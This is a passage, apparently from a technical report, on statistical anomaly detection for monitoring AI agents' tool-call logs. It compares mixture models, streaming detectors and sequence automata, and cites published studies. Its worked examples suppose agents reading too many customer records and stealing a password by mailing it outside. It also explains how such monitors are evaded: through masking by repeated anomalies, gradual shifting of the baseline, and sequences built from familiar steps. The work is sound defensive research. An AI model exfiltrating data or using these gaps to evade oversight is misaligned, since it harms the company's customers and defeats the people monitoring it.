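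Using BIC can also result in many modes. On the three industrial testbeds that Apartsin and Aperstein studied, it gave 22, 24 and 25. They nevertheless used 20 modes for one testbed and 40 for the other two, plus a separate mixture of 80 curves to describe the density in finer detail. A curve in such a model need not correspond to any recognisable kind of work.

There is some evidence that the number of central points, or prototypes, used to represent normal data matters. *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses several. Removing this part of the detector lowered the average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, from 0.642 to 0.581 over 15 data sets. The paper shows the effect of varying the number of prototypes on four of these sets. Both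 too few and too many hurt performance substantially on two of them, while the number hardly mattered on one. The detector also learned from labelled anomalies, of which the company has very few.

Hyndman and Frazier suggest a check that needs no labels: fit two or more plausible models and compare the observations that are most surprising under each. The company could do this with two, five and ten modes. If the same sessions rank highest each time, the exact number of modes probably doesn't matter. If session A ranks near the top with two modes but not with ten, somebody should look at the mode that covers it in the ten-mode model.

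No method can find a mode that is missing from the data. In *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, Sipple (2020) therefore advises sampling every hour of the day and every day of the week for climate-control devices, which behave differently when a building is empty. One month of the company's logs would leave out work that happens only at the end of the year, which would then cause false alerts until someone added it to the baseline.

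### Rare but legitimate work

A rare mode can cause false alerts even when it is in the baseline. Suppose 100 of the month's sessions help auditors and each reads about 20,000 records, with the same spread on the log scale as the exports. Their weight in the mixture is 0.001, which adds −ln 0.001 = 6.9 nats to the surprisal of every audit session. A typical audit session therefore scores 5.9, compared with 0.6 for a typical export.

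Only about 50 of the month's harmless support and export sessions would score as high as the audits, so the 150 highest-scoring harmless sessions would include all 100 audits. Session A would still score well above a typical audit, but reviewers would reach a dangerous session with a score of 5 only after all the audits.

Apartsin and Aperstein address this by leaving out the weights and using only the curve that fits best:

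s(x) = −maxⱼ ln N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

N is the density of a single bell curve with centre μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ. Under this nearest-component score, a typical audit and a typical export both score −1.0. They tested it on the WADI, HAI (industrial control) and SWaT (water treatment) testbeds. The AUROC figures below are averages over five training runs and cover only difficult anomalies, those that a simple range check on each sensor misses.

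| Score | WADI | HAI | SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted density | 0.694 | 0.802 | 0.952 |
| Nearest component | 0.665 | 0.797 | 0.922 |
| Both added together | 0.685 | 0.801 | 0.947 |

The nearest-component score did slightly worse than the weighted density on all three datasets, and adding the two together did not help. The differences on WADI and HAI are within the variation between training runs. The difference on SWaT is larger, but the 38 difficult observations in SWaT all come from a single attack. The two scores also used different mixtures, with 80 curves for the weighted density and 20 or 40 for the nearest component, so leaving out the weights may not be the only cause.

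There is a theoretical reason to expect some loss. If dangerous sessions were spread evenly over the whole range of features, they would make up a larger share of sessions wherever normal work is rare. Weighted surprisal would then give the best possible ranking, and the nearest-component score could at best equal it. In return, the nearest-component score would raise fewer false alerts about rare legitimate work, a benefit that Apartsin and Aperstein argue for but did not measure separately.

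Leaving out the weights is also risky if the baseline contains a small dangerous mode. In the earlier example, BIC selected a model with a separate curve for the ten similar sessions, but their average surprisal was still 7.6, high enough to attract attention. Their average nearest-component score would be −1.6, lower than the average for ordinary support sessions (−0.2). The company should use this score only if someone has checked every small mode. Alternatively, it could keep the weights and give audits a separate baseline, since the ticketing system can record which sessions are audits.

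### Tight and broad modes

Modes also differ in width, which a single density cut-off handles badly. If a tight mode and a broad mode contain equally many sessions, the broad one has a lower density, even at its centre, because its sessions are spread over a larger space. The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose two modes have equal weight and ten independent features, and one is ten times as wide as the other on every feature. The surprisal at the centre of the broad mode is then higher than at the centre of the tight one by 10 × ln 10, or about 23 nats.

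A session could therefore lie at a distance of 6.8 from the centre of the tight mode and score no higher than the most typical session in the broad mode. Fewer than two in a million harmless sessions in the tight mode would lie that far from the centre. A cut-off that flags such a session also flags every session in the broad mode.

Pang and Li show the same thing with a two-dimensional example. With a cut-off at a density of e⁻⁷, the boundary fits the sparse region well but accepts many anomalies near the dense one. Raising the cut-off to e⁻⁴·³ rejects all the normal points in the sparse region. They conclude that density is a poor guide to whether an observation is normal when the peaks differ. Their remedy is to keep the fitted curves but learn new weights and a new threshold that place the boundary as close as possible around the normal data, which they illustrate on synthetic data.

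A simpler remedy is to score each session by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest centre, so that the same proportion of harmless sessions falls outside each mode's boundary. LOF also adapts to each mode's width, because it compares each session with its nearest neighbours.

Whether either improves on plain density depends on where dangerous sessions fall. If they are spread evenly, plain density is still the best ranking, even though most false alerts will come from the broad mode. But an agent that misuses its access while doing routine work may produce a session only slightly different from that routine. If a nightly backup always copies 12 tables and one night copies 13, the change is small in absolute terms but large for that job. Distance relative to the width of the mode is the better measure here.

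### Which sessions to compare with

Session B stands out only when the company compares it with other support sessions. It is (3.0 − 0.7) ÷ 0.2 = 11.5 standard deviations above their mean. To make this comparison, the company replaces the density f(x) with the conditional density f(x | task).

Hyndman and Frazier give an example from cricket, where a batter who isn't dismissed finishes an innings "not out". Trent Boult of New Zealand was not out in 46 of his 94 innings. Sixteen batters with at least 20 innings have a higher proportion, so his record doesn't stand out by itself. But a model that accounts for a batter's runs per innings and when his career began predicts only 22 not-outs for Boult. Under this model, he was the second most anomalous of 3,214 batters.

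The company can use the task this way only if the log records it correctly. If the ticketing system lists session B as an export, the session scores as normal. The company also needs enough sessions in each group to know what is rare in that group. The table assumes that 20 identical copies of the agent share the work equally and that a typical customer writes in once a month.

| Comparison group | Sessions a month | Expected number beyond a 1-in-1,000 cut-off | Session A | Session B |
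|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100,000 | 100 | Stands out, with a mixture | Looks normal |
| Support task | 80,000 | 80 | Stands out | Stands out |
| One copy of the agent | 5,000 | 5 | Stands out, with a mixture | Looks normal |
| One customer | 1 | 0.001 | Too little data | Too little data |

As a rough guide, Hyndman and Frazier recommend having at least ten observations beyond the cut-off before relying on a simple count. The fleet and the support task easily meet this standard, and the export task would too, with 20. One copy of the agent has too few, but a curve fitted to its highest 10% of surprisals would use 500 observations, and they suggest a minimum of 50. A single customer would need about 40 years to produce the 500 sessions required to reach that minimum.

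Estimating an average takes much less data than estimating a rare extreme. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built Act-ONOMY, a scheme that sorts what agents do into 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. In this scheme, "executing" means carrying out a step, "grounding" means exchanging information with users, tools or other agents, and "reflecting" means examining past steps. They used language models to label 100 public sessions from each of three agents: AG2, which was solving mathematics problems, and HyperAgent and SWE-Agent, which were trying to fix reported software faults.

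| Share of labelled actions | AG2 | HyperAgent | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 20.3% | 17.3% | 29.5% |
| Grounding | 18.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| Reflecting | 0.8% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

They then repeatedly drew separate groups of 25 sessions and compared their profiles by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. The median distance between two groups was 0.060 to 0.069 when they came from the same agent and 0.149 to 0.244 when they came from different agents. So 25 sessions were enough to tell these agents apart by their average behaviour, though a group that small gives almost no information about what happens once in 1,000 sessions.

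The differences support separate baselines for agents of different designs, but they don't show how much comes from the agent and how much from the task. AG2 was the only agent doing mathematics. Reasoning made up 24.0% of HyperAgent's actions and 15.7% of SWE-Agent's even though both had the same kind of task, but they may have worked on different faults. The labels also cover the agents' written thoughts, which a tool gateway doesn't record. Human annotators agreed well on the ten broad actions (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on the sub-actions (0.44), so a baseline built on the sub-action labels would contain a lot of labelling noise.

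Identical copies of an agent can share a baseline. Sipple, whose method monitored more than 15,000 devices in 145 office buildings, recommends pooling equivalent devices because the shared baseline is more robust. The company's 20 copies have the same model, tools and instructions, so it should pool their sessions and divide them by task. An agent with a different model or different permissions should have its own baseline until the company has checked that its sessions look the same. Data from the whole fleet is still useful for tracking totals that no single session shows.

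A user's own history can still contribute if the company combines it with the baseline for the task. One standard formula for the combined mean is

(n × user's mean + m × task mean) ÷ (n + m)

where n is the number of sessions the user has had and m sets how many it takes to outweigh the task. Suppose a department has requested five exports averaging 4,000 records, or 3.6 on the log scale, and m is 20. Its expected value is (5 × 3.6 + 20 × 3.0) ÷ 25 = 3.12, or about 1,300 records. After 100 such exports it would be 3.5, or about 3,200. The department's large exports would then cause fewer false alerts, but if those exports were unauthorised from the start, they would gradually become part of the baseline, like the Friday mail.

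## Scoring each action as it arrives

The baselines described so far come from a month of stored sessions, which a program can read as many times as it needs. But to stop a dangerous action, a company has to score it while the agent is still working.

### Limits on a live detector

A streaming detector scores each record as it arrives and then uses the record to update its baseline. It reads each record only once and works within a fixed amount of memory, because the stream has no end. It must produce the score before the action takes effect, or soon enough afterwards for someone to limit the damage.

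Computing speed is the smallest of these problems for the company in the example, because at five actions per session its agents take 500,000 actions a month, or about one every five seconds. Getting the right information in time is harder. Before a call runs, the log contains its tool, its arguments and everything the agent has done so far, but not the result. The agent in Session B asked for 1,000 records by number, so a detector could have held the call. If the agent had asked for every customer in one city, the count would have appeared only in the database's response, and the gateway would have had to hold back the response instead.

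The examples below score each session once, by the log10 of the number of records it read. A live detector would score the running total after every call, against a baseline of running totals.

### Running averages

The cheapest baseline is a mean μ and a variance v that give recent records more weight. For each new value x, the standard formulas are:

- score: z = |x − μ| ÷ √v
- new mean: (1 − λ)μ + λx
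- new variance: (1 − λ)(v + λ(x − μ)²), using the old mean

The detector stores two numbers per feature, and each update takes a few multiplications. Its only setting is λ, between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.01, half the weight falls on the last 69 sessions, about half an hour of the company's work. With λ = 0.25, half falls on the last two or three.

The table shows how sessions A and B score when all sessions share one running average. The first row gives their scores after a long, ordinary mix of sessions. The second row adds ten consecutive support sessions after that mix, and the third adds one export after those ten.

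| Recent sessions | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of session A | Score of session B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix, λ = 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Ten support sessions, λ = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| The same ten, then one export | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Session B always scores the same as an ordinary export. Session A looks suspicious after a run of support sessions, but a single export inflates the variance so much that session A's score drops to 0.5. No value of λ solves this, because session A lies between the two peaks. Wherever the running mean is, at least one kind of ordinary session is farther from it than session A is. An audit that reads 20,000 records scores 3.3 in the ordinary mix and would cause a false alert every time.

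The company can avoid most of this problem by keeping a separate running average for each task, which means storing only a few more numbers. Sessions A and B then both stand out, as they do against a fixed baseline for support work. However, the company has to know the tasks in advance, and each task's distribution has to have a single peak.

### Half-Space Trees

*Fast Anomaly Detection for Streaming Data* (Tan, Ting and Liu, 2011) describes a method that divides the range of possible values into cells and counts how many recent records fall in each, without using averages.

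The program builds the cells before any data arrive. It scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and gives each tree a random work range that extends beyond these limits. In each tree, it picks a feature at random, cuts that feature's work range in half at the midpoint, and repeats this in both halves to a depth of 15. The cuts differ between trees because the work ranges differ. The default is 25 trees.

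Each node of a tree has two counters. One holds the counts from the last complete window of 250 records, and the other collects counts for the current window. To score a record, the program follows it down the tree until it reaches the maximum depth or a node whose old count is 25 or less. The tree's score is then:

count at that node × 2^(depth of the node)

The program adds up the scores of all the trees, and a low total means an anomaly. Multiplying a node's count by 2^depth makes nodes of different sizes comparable, since a node at depth 3 covers an eighth of the space. If the data were spread evenly, every node would score 250. After each window, the program replaces the old counts with the new ones and starts counting again.

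The next table shows one such tree. Record counts range from 0 to 5 on the log scale, and the first cut is at 2.5. The last window contained 200 support sessions and 50 exports.

| Session | log10 | Cell where the path ends | Depth | Old count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support session | 0.7 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 8 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Ordinary export, session B | 3.0 | 2.97 to 3.13 | 6 | 19 | 1,216 |
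| Session A | 1.8 | 1.25 to 2.5 | 3 | usually 0 or 1 | 0 or 8 |
| Audit | 4.3 | 3.75 to 5 | 3 | usually 0 | 0 |

The tree handles two modes without anyone specifying the number, and session A stands out clearly. The method needs many trees because some isolate session A less well. For example, a tree whose first cut falls at 1.0 puts session A in a cell with about 13 of the busier support sessions, for a score of 208. Rare but legitimate audits look just as anomalous as session A.

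This method can't detect session B until the company adds the task as a feature. With two features, nearly every tree soon makes a cut that separates support sessions from exports. With the earlier 12-column feature vector, a path of six cuts would use the task in only 41% of trees, so unhelpful columns weaken this method too.

With the default settings, memory is fixed at about 1.6 million nodes across 25 trees, and each record passes through at most 15 levels per tree. Tan and colleagues processed 567,497 network records in 48 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium, or about 85 microseconds per record.

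To test the updates, they also ran a version that learned only from the first 250 records. On a data set of mail traffic followed by web traffic, the AUROC was 0.996 with updates and 0.387 without them. On two data sets with little or no change over time, updates made no difference. The data set closest to the company's situation is mail traffic alone, in which about 0.03% of 95,156 records were attacks. The AUROC there was 0.875 with updates, the lowest of the six data sets.

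The window size needs more thought than these results suggest. At the company's rate, 250 sessions go by in under two hours, so at nine in the morning the baseline would consist of early-morning sessions. A window of 10,000 sessions would cover three days.

### Robust Random Cut Forest

*Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams* (Guha, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) bases the cuts on the data. Each tree holds a random sample of the stream, for example 256 records. The program picks a feature with probability proportional to its range in the sample, cuts at a random point in that range, and does the same to each part until every record is alone.

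When a new record enters the sample, the program inserts it into the tree and can delete another to make room. The team proved that this tree has the same distribution as one built from scratch on the new sample. The company can sample uniformly from the whole stream or favour recent records, and can switch between these without changing the trees. Memory use grows with the number of trees, records per tree and features. The time to update a tree grows with the number of features and the tree's depth.

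The score measures how much a record complicates the description of the others. Removing a record from a tree also removes the cut that isolated it, so every record on the other side of that cut moves up one level. The number of records that move is the record's displacement. If two dangerous sessions are nearly identical, each has a low displacement because removing one moves only the other. The method therefore also considers removing groups. For every branch that contains the record, it divides the number of records on the other side of the cut by the number in the branch, and takes the largest result. The average of this result over all trees is the record's collusive displacement.

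Suppose a sample holds 205 support sessions and 51 exports, and the program inserts session A. If a tree separates session A from the exports first and then from the support sessions, removing session A moves 205 records. In the opposite order, removing it moves 51. Other cuts often come first and reduce these numbers, but the average across trees should be at least about 60. An ordinary export should usually score below 10, and so should session B if the task isn't a feature. By the same rough estimate, an audit would score about 90.

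Inserting the record matters for session A. The better-known Isolation Forest also uses random cuts, but it normally scores a new record by following cuts made without that record. Guha and colleagues show that this can fail for a point between two clusters. Once a cut has separated the clusters, the new point falls on one side and follows the same path as the ordinary points there.

They also tested anomalies that lie between clusters of normal points, in data where most features are irrelevant. The data had two clusters of 1,000 points, far apart on one feature, with ten anomalies halfway between them. The other 29 features contained only slight noise. Isolation Forest picks features with equal probability, so only one cut in 30 falls on the useful feature. In ten trials, it scored between 48 and 430 points at least as high as the highest-scoring anomaly. Collusive displacement put the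 ten anomalies among the 20 highest scores most of the time. Its first cut falls on the useful feature more than four times in five, because that feature has by far the widest range.

Because of this preference, the units matter. If the company used raw record counts, with a range of thousands, almost no cuts would fall on a task column that runs from 0 to 1, and session B would stay hidden. On the log scale, about a quarter of first cuts would fall on the task column.

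The main test on real data used half-hourly taxi passenger numbers in New York over seven months, with holidays, a marathon and a blizzard as the anomalies. With samples of 256 records, the random cut forest had a precision of 87%, compared with 42% for Isolation Forest. Its recall, the share of anomalous half-hours it caught, was 44%, compared with 37%. The labels were crude, however, because they marked every half-hour of a holiday as anomalous. The comparison left out Half-Space Trees because earlier work had found that they did not improve on Isolation Forest.

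### Online mixtures and density trees

A Gaussian mixture can also learn from a stream. For each new record, a common method first works out the probability rⱼ that the record belongs to mode j, and then makes a small step:

- new weight: wⱼ + λ(rⱼ − wⱼ)
- new mean: μⱼ + λ(rⱼ ÷ wⱼ)(x − μⱼ)

The variances change in the same way, and the score is the surprisal. With one feature and well-fitted modes, sessions A and B get the same scores as they did under the fixed mixture, so only session A stands out.

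A detector that discounts old data loses its modes for rare legitimate work first. An audit scores about 38 if the mixture has no mode for it, and about 6 once it has one. But with λ = 0.01 and one audit per 1,000 sessions, the audit mode's weight would shrink to almost nothing between audits. To prevent this, the company would need a λ well below the weight of its smallest mode, which would make the detector slow to adapt to anything else.

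The number of modes also has to come from somewhere. Mohaghegh Neyshabouri and Kozat (2018), in *Sequential Outlier Detection based on Incremental Decision Trees*, let it grow. Their method divides the data space into regions and fits one simple curve in each, from running averages. If the records in a region no longer look as though they came from one curve, it splits the region in two. The density p(x) is a weighted sum of all the curves, and after each record the weight of curve i changes in proportion to

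exp(θ fᵢ(x) ÷ p(x))

where fᵢ is the density of that curve and θ is the learning rate. Curves that predicted the record well gain weight. For a given set of regions, the pair proved that the total surprisal exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of records. The average excess per record therefore shrinks towards zero.

This guarantee covers how well the density fits the stream, including any dangerous sessions in it. The running averages give every past record in a region equal weight, so they change slowly in a region with a long history. The method can also adjust its alert threshold, but only when someone supplies a true label, and the company has at most ten dangerous examples a month.

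### How the methods compare

The memory figures assume 12 features. The scores use the record count alone.

| | Running average | Half-Space Trees | Robust Random Cut Forest | Online mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Shift mean and variance | Add 1 to counters, replace counts after each window | Insert the record, delete another | Shift each mode according to fit |
| Score | Standard deviations from the mean | Count × 2^depth (low is anomalous) | Collusive displacement | Surprisal |
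| Memory | 24 numbers | 1.6 million nodes | 100 trees of 256 records, about 307,000 numbers plus the cuts | 182 numbers for two modes |
| Work per record | A few steps per feature | Up to 15 levels in each of 25 trees | One path per tree for each insertion or deletion | One density per mode |
| Main settings | λ | Window, depth, number of trees | Sample size, number of trees, favouring of recent data, units | λ, number of modes |
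| Two modes | Merges them | Separates them | Separates them | Separates them |
| Session A | Looks normal | Stands out | Stands out | Stands out |
| Rare audits | False alerts | False alerts | False alerts | Fewer false alerts once they have a mode |

None of the four methods detects session B without information about the task. A company that knows its agents' tasks could start with a running average for each one and add a tree method to catch combinations of features that nobody anticipated. *Online Isolation Forest*, by Leveni, Cassales and colleagues, describes a newer tree method that performed about as well as other online detectors in their tests.

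It is less clear that the baseline should change with every record. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods that don't update with ten that do, on 17 collections of real measurements from industry, medicine and other fields. Methods that learned once from an initial batch and then stayed fixed did better in most streaming settings. The gap narrowed on series whose normal behaviour changed over time, but the updating methods still did no better.

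This seems to contradict the result for Half-Space Trees, but in that test the fixed version had learned from only 250 records before the traffic changed completely. The benchmark also contains many anomalies that last for some time, which detectors of single unusual points handle badly. Updating may help more on an agent log than it does on these data. Still, a company could reasonably begin with a fixed baseline built from a month of sessions and require any updating detector to beat it.

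### When dangerous actions become normal

A detector that learns from every record also learns from the dangerous ones. Each time a dangerous action is repeated, the baseline moves closer to it and the next repetition scores lower, an effect called masking. The table assumes a running average over support sessions only, with λ = 0.01, and copies of session A that arrive one after another.

| Copies of session A already in the baseline | Score of the next copy |
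|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 |

With a threshold of 3, the alerts stop after eight copies. The score falls mostly because the variance grows quickly when a value is far from the mean. If the ten dangerous sessions were spread evenly over the month, there would be no masking, because each one's weight in the baseline would become negligible long before the next arrived. A burst lowers the score less when λ is smaller. With λ = 0.0001, the score after ten copies is still 5.4, but half the weight then falls on the most recent 6,900 or so sessions, so the detector takes days to adjust to a legitimate change.

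Repeated anomalies can also mask one another in the trees. The published algorithm counts every record, including those it has just scored as anomalous, although Tan and colleagues describe their method as learning from normal data only. In the traced tree, ten copies of session A in one window would raise its score from 0 to 80 in the next, making it look less anomalous. Collusive displacement resists masking better because it can remove the copies as a group. Ten copies in a sample could still score up to about 20, but 51 copies would look much like the exports. *Random Cut Forests, Games and Diffusion over Approximately Nested Anisotropic Local Geometry* (Guha, 2026) reports that a forest can resist near-duplicates without searching for groups if its user fixes in advance how much data the comparison must include.

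The simplest guard is to score a record before it enters the baseline. The company can also keep high-scoring records out. MemStream, one of the detectors that Parrino and colleagues describe, adds a record to its memory only if the record is normal enough. But this also keeps out new legitimate work, so the approved database move would cause alerts until somebody added it by hand. Records just below the limit still get in, and a patient attacker could use them to shift the baseline gradually. Tests for slow change, such as CUSUM, are better suited to detecting such a shift.

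A softer guard limits how far any one record can move the baseline. If the detector caps each deviation at three standard deviations when updating the baseline, the score after ten copies of session A is 3.5 instead of 2.7. This gives a reviewer more time but doesn't prevent masking.

Random sampling also helps. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) points out that small samples break up tight clusters of anomalies, so each anomaly can stand out on its own. A uniform sample of 256 sessions from the company's month would have about a 2.5% chance of containing any of the ten dangerous ones. A sample that favours recent sessions loses this protection during a burst.

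Finally, the company can delay updates until reviewers have dealt with the alerts, and run an old, fixed baseline alongside the live one. If a session looks normal against the live baseline but not against the fixed one, either the work has changed or masking has begun.

### Tests on agents

No published work appears to test Half-Space Trees or Robust Random Cut Forest on the logs of AI agents. Robust Random Cut Forest is used elsewhere, including in OpenSearch, an open-source program for searching and analysing logs. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes how OpenSearch can apply it to security logs to flag unusual logins that break no rule.

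The closest study of agents, *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025), uses running averages. Its method, Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring, converts about 15 measurements into z-scores over a rolling window of 80 and combines them into five scores for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost. It keeps a running average of each score, with λ = 0.25, and raises an alert when a score deviates far from its average.

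A joint test checks for unusual combinations, such as a jump in efficiency together with a fall in safety. It measures the squared Mahalanobis distance of the five scores from their running mean and raises an alert above 15.1. If normal scores follow a five-dimensional bell curve, 1% of their squared distances exceed this threshold.

Shukla simulated agents that modernise software, check data and draft credit memos, then injected faults such as goal drift, in which agents depart from their instructions. The goal drift results are averages over ten runs.

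| Method | Delay before detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Running averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Joint test only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| Both | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

Combining the two tests clearly helped in this simulation. But the same person designed the faults and the detector, and the text gives the gain over fixed thresholds as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds, while the table implies 6.7. The low false-positive rate also depends on the threshold. Catching 95% of all the injected faults meant flagging 7.5% of harmless cases, which for the company would be about 7,500 false alerts a month. The study also used 8,400 real events from an office assistant, which two people labelled with good agreement (a kappa of 0.82), but the delays and false-positive rates in the table come from the simulation.

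The joint test assumes that normal behaviour has a single centre. If an agent has two very different tasks, the test would miss sessions that fall between them, just as a single average does. The published procedure also updates each running average before comparing the new score with it. With λ = 0.25, this shrinks every deviation by a quarter, which slightly masks anomalies.

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) guarded against masking in one of their two kinds of z-score. They studied an early-stage agent system for checking company accounts, using 120 synthetic sets of ten documents. They ran the system on a clean version of every set and on a version with an injected error for 100 of them, for a total of 220 runs.

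A within-run z-score compares one document with all the documents in the same run, including itself. A cross-run z-score compares a run's average with only the other runs, so an extreme run can't inflate the standard deviation used to judge it. Most alerts required a z-score of 2.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the totals are weak evidence about the two z-scores. A fixed rule produced 10,057 of the 10,136 within-run findings. Only 79 came from z-scores, compared with 97 cross-run findings, 74 of which came from a timing check that the paper lists as within-run in one place and cross-run in another. The team rated 24% of the cross-run findings critical, but these were all the findings of one check, which had that rating from the start.

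Neither kind of z-score separated the runs with injected errors from the clean ones. The system treated every document as an invoice and never passed related documents to the stage that should have compared them, so it behaved the same way whether or not there was an error. The features therefore contained no trace of the errors, and better statistics could not have detected them.

The difference between the two z-scores still matters for short sessions. If a value counts towards its own mean and standard deviation, its z-score can't exceed (n − 1) ÷ √n, where n is the number of values. For ten documents, the limit is 2.85. Suppose nine documents average 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth takes 100 seconds. Its z-score is 2.8 with itself included and 90 with itself left out. Boston and colleagues set a threshold of 3 for some within-run checks on efficiency, and this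 limit may explain why those checks found nothing. In the company's five-action sessions the limit is only 1.8, so a within-session threshold of 2 would never flag any action, even a call for a million records.

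## Finding unusual sequences of actions

The detectors described so far score the content of single actions or the totals of a session. They don't use the order of actions, so they can miss a session in which each action is ordinary but the sequence is dangerous.

### A theft in three steps

Suppose the company's agent has to fetch a database password before each export. It then reads the customer records, usually compresses them into one file, and mails them to the department that asked. About once a day it also backs up the password by compressing it and storing it in the company's vault. One day, the agent does this instead:

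1. It calls read_secret and gets the database password.
2. It calls compress_file and puts the password in a file.
3. It calls send_mail and sends the file to an outside address.

The agent takes each of these actions hundreds of times a day. Even the sequence looks much like an ordinary export, missing only the step that reads customer records. Most of the methods below start from the names of the tools, so the outside address doesn't help them detect the sequence.

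### Surprisal from a transition table

A transition table counts how often one action follows another. The table below covers the company's 20,000 export sessions in a month, some of which run several exports in a row. Here, surprisal is −ln(share).

| Action | Next action | Count | Share | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | read_secret | 20,000 | 100% | 0 |
| read_secret | read_customers | 24,975 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
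| read_secret | compress_file | 25 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| read_customers | compress_file | 19,980 | 80% | 0.22 |
| read_customers | send_mail | 4,995 | 20% | 1.6 |
| compress_file | send_mail | 19,980 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| compress_file | store_file | 25 | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| send_mail | read_secret | 5,000 | 20% | 1.6 |
| send_mail | end | 19,975 | 80% | 0.22 |
| store_file | end | 25 | 100% | 0 |

In the theft, the four transitions from start to end have surprisals of 0, 6.9, 0.001 and 0.22. The company can summarise a session by the mean or the largest of its surprisals.

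| Session | Transitions | Mean surprisal | Maximum surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary export | 5 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| The theft | 4 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Nine ordinary exports, then the theft | 40 | 0.59 | 6.9 |
| Ten harmless exports without compression | 31 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| Password backup | 4 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

The mean detects the theft when it makes up the whole session. If the agent runs nine exports before the theft, the mean drops below that of a harmless session whose exports are small enough to send uncompressed. The maximum stays at 6.9 however much ordinary work surrounds the theft. But long harmless sessions have more chances to include one rare step, so they cause more of the false alerts.

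Neither the maximum nor the mean separates the theft from the 25 harmless backups. Each backup has the same maximum as the theft and a higher mean, because it contains two rare transitions and the theft contains only one. The table records only pairs of consecutive actions. It shows that compress_file sometimes follows read_secret and that send_mail nearly always follows compress_file, but not that the agent has never done read_secret, compress_file and send_mail in a row.

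### Longer sequences

The method that Forrest and colleagues used on system calls also records pairs of calls that aren't adjacent, but it would miss this theft too. Backups contain read_secret followed by compress_file, and exports contain compress_file followed by send_mail. Uncompressed exports contain the last pair, in which send_mail comes two places after read_secret. Every pair in the theft is already in the database, so the mismatch rate is zero.

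A database of complete three-action sequences does catch the theft, since read_secret, compress_file, send_mail is not in it. To turn this into a surprisal, the company needs a probability for something it has never seen. A common solution is to add 1 to every count:

P(next action) = (count of that action + 1) ÷ (count of all actions + number of possible actions)

Here there are six possible continuations, including the end of the session. After read_secret and compress_file, the agent stored the file 25 times out of 25. Sending it instead has a probability of 1 ÷ 31, or 3.4 nats, while storing it has a probability of 26 ÷ 31, or 0.2 nats. The earlier steps are about equally surprising in both sessions, so the session with the theft now has the higher total surprise. But 3.4 nats is low compared with the 10.1 nats that the same formula gives to an unseen action straight after read_secret,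 where the company has 25,000 examples of what comes next. The company has fewer examples of each longer sequence, so it has weaker evidence that a new one is odd.

These tables store sequences from all legitimate workflows together, without recording which workflow each came from. If the sequences are short, a session can begin as one workflow and end as another without being flagged, which is how the theft goes undetected. Longer sequences prevent this, but more valid orderings are then missing from the table and get flagged as new. Five tools can form 125 sequences of three actions and 15,625 sequences of six, and a month of logs will contain only some of the valid ones.

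### Automata learned from traces

An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an agent's log in three steps. The method first arranges all sessions in a tree that branches wherever the actions in two sessions differ. It then merges all points in the tree that the agent reached by the same action. Finally, it drops any arrow that the agent followed only once in the log, unless that arrow is the only way out of its state.

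The resulting automaton has one state per kind of action, plus a starting state, so it is the transition table in another form. Cho and colleagues found that its predictions matched those of a plain table of pairs almost exactly. The automata had between 7 and 43 states on 12 public collections of agent runs, which covered work such as coding, web browsing and customer service.

The team measures how well a session fits an automaton by its replay fitness, the share of the session's actions for which the automaton has an arrow. New sessions from the same agents had an average fitness of at least 0.997. On eight of the collections, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences whose steps the team had shuffled. They were weakest when the team deleted a single action, rejecting only 61% to 98% of the altered sequences, depending on the collection. The password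 theft also differs from a normal sequence by one deleted action, and the company's automaton would accept it because the backups add the arrow that would otherwise be missing.

An older algorithm, Alergia, merges two points only if similar actions follow them. Given enough data, it could use separate states for compress_file after read_secret and compress_file after read_customers, which would make the theft look unusual. But it needed up to six times as many states on these logs. When Cho and colleagues used the two kinds of automaton to predict which runs would fail, Alergia's did worse on eight of nine collections. They attribute this to fewer observations in each state.

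The team also worked out how many sessions are enough to see every transition at least once:

N ≥ (1 ÷ p) × ln(r ÷ δ)

Here r is the number of transitions, p is the share of sessions that contain the rarest one, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing any. In the company's table, r is 10 and p is 25 ÷ 20,000. To keep the chance of missing any transition to 5%, the company needs about 4,200 export sessions, or six days of logs. The formula assumes that sessions are independent. The company would need somewhat more sessions because the method drops transitions that appear only once.

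A valid order of actions that uses a new arrow lowers the fitness, and the automaton can't distinguish it from a dangerous one. The automaton does accept valid orders that recombine known arrows, which may help when the company changes the model behind its agent. On customer-service tasks, one automaton built from the runs of four language models had an arrow for every action that each model took.

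### Models that predict the next event

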